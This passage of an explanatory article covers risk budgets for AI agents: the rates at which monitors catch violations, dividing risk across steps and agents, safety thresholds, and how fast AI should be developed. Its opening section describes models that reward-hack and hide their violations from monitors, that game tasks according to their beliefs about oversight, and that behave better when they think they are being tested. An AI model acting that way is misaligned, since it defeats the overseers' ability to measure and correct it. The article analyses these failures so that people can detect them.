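| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

A developer would see a 10% improvement if they counted only the mentioned shortcuts, or 61% if they counted suspicious words, even though signs of reward hacking had increased by 26%. Those signs are not confirmed cases, so the true figures could be quite different.

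Every objective can be gamed because the developer calculates it from recorded costs or from a model fitted to them. If monitoring catches a fraction $d$ of violations, the expected recorded total is $d$ times the true one. A limit of 10 recorded violations per run allows 20 real ones at $d=0.5$ and 100 at $d=0.1$. Training can lower the recorded total by reducing violations or by reducing $d$, and the reward is the same either way. A recorded peak can be even less reliable, since missing a single hour may remove the peak completely. CVaR will be too low if the worst runs look ordinary in the record, and a probability model fitted to a misleading record will be too optimistic.

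Google's response is to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. This keeps the reasoning useful as a warning, but developers can still weaken it through how they select models. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 10 are safe, 10 hide their violations and 80 commit them openly. If a developer rejects every model that the monitor flags, 20 candidates remain, and the share that hide their violations rises from a tenth to half.

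A developer therefore needs a second check that isn't used in training or selection. Reviewers could thoroughly examine a random sample of runs, including the files and servers the agent changed. If they find 20 violations and the monitor had flagged 12 of them, $d$ is about 60%. A fall in $d$ during training would be a warning even if the number of flagged violations also fell.

Agents that behave better when they think someone is testing them cause a related problem. According to OpenAI, awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Experiments in *why do models task game* showed that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game a task depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability.

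Suppose an agent fails in 0.1% of runs when it believes it is being tested and in 2% otherwise. If it believes this in 90% of test runs but only 5% of real ones, its failure rate is 0.29% in tests and 1.9% in real runs. Extra test runs would only measure the 0.29% more precisely. The developer would have to make the tests harder to distinguish from real work and audit some of the real work.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. How much safer this makes operators' own agents depends on whether the improvement carries over to work that nobody grades.

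Operators can also remove some exploits by restricting what an agent can do. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The server company could deny its agent permission to edit its own logs, delete backups or start other agents. The first restriction has almost no downside for the company. The second is harder to accept, because old backups fill up storage and someone else would have to delete them.

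## How should a risk budget be set and divided?

A company that keeps one account for each thing at risk can stop agents from splitting their work to evade a limit. It still has to decide who may draw on each account and how much risk the account should allow. That amount is the *risk budget*, the total integrated risk or probability of catastrophe that an agent or group of agents may use.

### From one run to a million

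A budget can cover one run, one agent, all copies of a model, a company or a whole society. Suppose a regulator allows each run a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe. Each agent completes 100 runs a year, each model has 10,000 copies, each company has two such models, and there are five companies. The limit then permits these totals:

| What the total covers | Runs per year | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
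|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 0.0001% |
| One agent | 100 | 0.01% |
| All copies of one model | 1 million | 63% |
| One company | 2 million | 86% |
| All five companies | 10 million | over 99.99% |

These figures treat failures as independent, so they would be too high if the danger came from a flaw that every copy shared.

Setting the total first and then dividing it is safer. To keep the total for all five companies at 1% a year, the regulator could allow each run only about a 1 in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That share has to shrink as use grows, because with a fixed limit per run, the expected number of catastrophes doubles whenever the number of runs doubles.

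The scope of a risk budget should depend on who would be harmed. A bank worried about losing its own database needs a budget covering the agents that can reach it. If an agent could help cause a pandemic, the budget has to cover every such agent in the world. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified that humanity would accept an extinction risk of around 1 in 100 million a year. Divided evenly among 10 million runs a year, that allows a risk of 1 in a quadrillion per run, which is too small to confirm by testing.

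Anthropic moved towards a society-wide view when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The previous version committed the company to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels. The new version adds recommendations for the whole industry, because the overall risk depends on several developers. For example, if four other companies each take a 1% risk, Anthropic can't keep the total below 1% even if its own risk is zero.

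A society-wide budget needs someone with the authority to divide it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that no existing law or body enforces a common minimum standard across companies. California's SB 53, for example, penalises developers only for failing to follow their own safety frameworks.

### Taking risk where it buys most

Giving every step an equal share is the simplest way to divide a budget within a run, but it is wasteful. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, explain why with the example of a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall during a race. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver leaves a narrow safety margin at the corners and a wide one elsewhere. Ono and Williams call this *risk allocation*.

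By the union bound, if the risks allowed at each step add up to $\delta$, the chance of any failure is at most $\delta$. Their algorithm looks for a good division:

1. Give each of the $T$ steps a share of $\delta/T$.
2. Plan the best path that respects those shares.
3. Where the path stays clear of its safety margin, the step isn't using its whole share, so reduce the share towards the risk the path actually takes.
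4. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps where the path touches its margin, and plan again.

No round makes the plan worse, but the algorithm can stop before it reaches the best division. In a follow-up paper, *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams prove that the allocation problem is convex for linear systems with normally distributed disturbances, provided the objective is convex and the budget is no more than 50%. Under these conditions, other methods can find the best division without getting stuck at a local optimum.

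The server agent offers a simple example. Suppose a job has three steps and a total risk budget of 81 in 10,000. At each step, the agent can save time by skipping checks, but each extra unit of risk saves less time than the one before. If $r$ is the step's risk in units of 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Step | Hours saved | Equal share of risk | Hours saved | Best share of risk | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
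| Copy files | $\sqrt{r}$ | 27 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Update software | $4\sqrt{r}$ | 27 | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| Move database | $8\sqrt{r}$ | 27 | 42 | 64 | 64 |
| Total | | 81 | 68 | 81 | 81 |

The best division saves 13 more hours at the same total risk. It is best because one more unit of risk would save about half an hour at any of the three steps, so shifting risk between them gains nothing. With equal shares, an extra unit would save about 46 minutes when moving the database but only 6 minutes when copying files.

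However, this division raises the peak risk, which is the risk of the most dangerous step, from 27 to 64 in 10,000. If the company also capped each step at 40, the agent could still save 77 hours by dividing the remaining 41 units between the other two steps. In this example, the cap lowers the peak by more than a third and loses only 4 of the 81 hours saved.

Ono and Williams tested their algorithm on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay close to the seafloor with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. An older method kept the vehicle at an average height of 99.3 metres, with a failure rate below 0.001%. Their algorithm lowered the average to 55.2 metres, with a failure rate of 3.7%. A third method reached 51.1 metres but broke the limit by failing 8.5% of the time. It also took 481 seconds to plan a 100-second path, while their algorithm took four seconds.

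The comparison probably overstates the benefit of dividing risk well. Ono and Williams attribute the older method's caution to its equal treatment of every step. But a 5% risk budget split equally over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step. A path that used the full allowance at even one step would have failed far more often than the older method did, so that method must have been overcautious in other ways too.

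Several agents can also share a budget. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* (Williams and Ono, 2009) treats risk as a good that agents buy in a simulated market. The price rises until the agents' total demand matches the budget. If a separate agent handled each of the three server steps, together they would demand 324 units at a price of 15 minutes per unit, four times the budget. At 30 minutes per unit, they would demand 81, which matches the budget. An agent that understated its risk would pay too little, so the market still needs an independent estimate of each plan's risk.

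### When the budget expires or runs out

An agent that makes decisions during a run has to choose between using its risk budget now and saving it for later. Suppose the server agent has enough budget for one risky shortcut and will get three chances to take one. Each shortcut would save between 0 and 10 hours, with every value equally likely, and the agent learns how much time it would save only when the chance arrives.

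At the last chance, the agent has no further use for leftover budget, so it accepts any saving, for an average of 5 hours. At the second chance, it should therefore accept only a saving above 5 hours. Following that rule saves an average of 6.25 hours from then on, so at the first chance the agent should accept only a saving above 6.25 hours. As the budget nears its expiry, the agent accepts the same danger for smaller savings.

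The company may not want to risk its database to save ten minutes, even if the budget allows it. It could require a minimum benefit for each unit of risk, or let the agent carry unused budget into the next run. Carryover gives the agent less reason to rush to use its remaining budget at the end of a run, but it also lets the agent save up for a large spike in risk, so the amount carried over needs a cap.

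An agent that runs out of risk budget halfway through a database migration may create more risk by stopping than by finishing. Before starting, it should check that it has enough budget to finish or to back out safely, and the company should keep some budget in reserve for emergencies.

Sauté RL gives the same penalty at every step after the budget runs out, however large the excess, so an agent already over budget has little reason to avoid further harm. Penalizing each additional unit of harm gives the agent a reason to limit it.

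### What AI thresholds specify

An operator can use a limit as a budget only if it specifies the event, its maximum probability, the period and what the limit covers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts aviation and nuclear limits, which give these details, with the *capability thresholds* that AI companies mostly use. These thresholds trigger safeguards when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, but they don't specify how likely harm is.

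The table compares several limits, including company thresholds that Anterola and colleagues quote and the monthly cap that Gan analysed:

| Limit | Event | Maximum probability | Period | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation guidance | Catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion | Flight hour | One failure condition |
| UK nuclear limit | Death | 1 in 10,000 | Year | One plant |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No number | None | One developer |
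| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Added expected harm "at severe scale" | No number | None | One model |
| OpenAI, "High" cyber capability | Model can automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, among other triggers | No number | None | One model |
| Cap analysed by Gan | Existential catastrophe | 1%, for example | Month | One company |
| Russell's estimate of what people would accept | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million | Year | Humanity |

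Companies sometimes define the harm in numbers but leave out the probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework a score of 10% for quantifying its risk tolerance. The framework defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't specify an acceptable probability of such harm.

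Anterola and colleagues propose expected annual harm as a common unit for misuse risk. They multiply the number of attacks per year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. The result also depends on how widely the developer releases the model. Under their central assumptions, the developer of a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would have to limit access to about 1.5% of the public-release level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They chose many of the inputs themselves to illustrate the method, so the figure is not a forecast.

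They also acknowledge that their annual total doesn't match SB 53, which counts damage from a single incident. A thousand attacks that each cost $2 million add up to $2 billion a year, but none comes near the law's threshold. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion attack adds only $100 million to expected annual harm, but the attack itself would far exceed the threshold. A regulator who cares about both cases needs one limit on the annual total and another on single incidents, just as integrated and peak risk need separate limits.

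### Should the limits be numbers?

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) favour numerical estimates, such as the probability that harm exceeds a given level within a given period. They argue that phrases like "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. They also acknowledge obstacles to numerical estimates. Incident records often omit what the AI contributed, and most current risk models assume without justification that their parameters are independent. That assumption can greatly change the result. If an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 3% of the time when the stages are independent, but 50% of the time when one AI capability decides them all.

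The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has been more cautious. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that capabilities are currently easier to measure than risk, though capability thresholds alone may miss how people will use a system. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds neglect the likelihood of harm, but that a single risk score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to quantify, and there is no relevant historical data on loss of control.

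Even supporters of numerical risk limits sometimes base limits on capabilities instead. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical limit on biological risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) likewise lists practical thresholds for biological and chemical risk among open research problems.

For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues would require extra safeguards once a model completes a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network with a fixed amount of computation. To keep one lucky run from triggering the rule, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But a single success always puts the lower end of their chosen type of interval above zero, so one lucky run would still be enough.

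A range of probabilities is more useful than a word and avoids the false precision of a single figure. Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the main conclusions of its August report were words such as "low". A regulator with a 1% risk budget could see from an estimate of 0.1% to 3% that the evidence isn't good enough to approve the plan. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already allows companies to report a range of probabilities and a range of damage, and requires a safety margin.

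Companies also need a fixed baseline. Many judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, the amount it adds to the risk from existing technology. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) warns that a moving baseline can allow "risk creep". If each release is allowed to raise the existing risk by 10%, ten releases can multiply it by about 2.6.

### Moving quickly through a dangerous period

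A budget for a whole society can favour a path with a higher hazard rate if the danger ends sooner. A hazard of 1% a year for 50 years gives a 39% chance of catastrophe, while 5% a year for 5 years gives 23%. A cap of 2% a year would rule out the second path, although its total risk is lower.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) develops this argument for technological progress and distinguishes two kinds of risk. *State risk* comes from being at a dangerous level of technology, such as possessing nuclear weapons. *Transition risk* comes from developing new technology, such as building an AI with unknown and immediate effects.

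If all risk is state risk, the hazard $\delta(A)$ depends only on the level of technology $A$. Writing $\dot A$ for the speed of progress, the total is

$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA .$$

Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, so it halves the total hazard. The hazard may still rise in the short term, because society reaches the more dangerous levels sooner. If $X$ is infinite, catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't help. Stopping forever at a level with any constant positive hazard also makes catastrophe certain.

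Transition risk can reverse the conclusion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard grow in proportion to $\dot A^{\,\zeta}$. At $\zeta=1$, going ten times as fast makes the hazard ten times as high for a tenth of the time, so the total risk stays the same. Above 1, going faster raises the total, perhaps because several dangerous experiments at once are worse than the same experiments in sequence. In the example of 50 years and 5 years, the hazard rises only fivefold, which corresponds to a $\zeta$ of about 0.7, but nobody has measured $\zeta$ for AI.

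The argument also assumes that the danger ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think there are good reasons to believe in such a "time of perils" but, citing Thorstad, note that few people have defended the idea. If the faster path leads to a lasting hazard of 1% a year instead of safety, its chance of catastrophe over 50 years is 51%, compared with 39% for the slower path. The faster path is safer over that period only if its later hazard is below about 0.5% a year.

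Safety measures may not keep pace either. In one of their examples, precautions improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. Faster progress can then turn a finite total risk into an infinite one. They expect a well-governed society to respond better, because a richer society has more to lose and can more easily give up some consumption for safety. For AI, their conclusion holds only if policymakers make this trade-off optimally, AI speeds up technology across the board, and $\zeta$ is not much above 1. They note that the first assumption conflicts with work by Shulman and Thornley.

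Under those assumptions, they conclude that even someone who cares only about reducing total risk should prefer faster AI development. The conclusion doesn't cover how strictly to regulate the deployment of existing AI, or whether to slow particular kinds of AI development. People who care mainly about the near future may reasonably disagree, because in the first five years of the example, the faster path carries a 23% chance of catastrophe and the slower one 5%.
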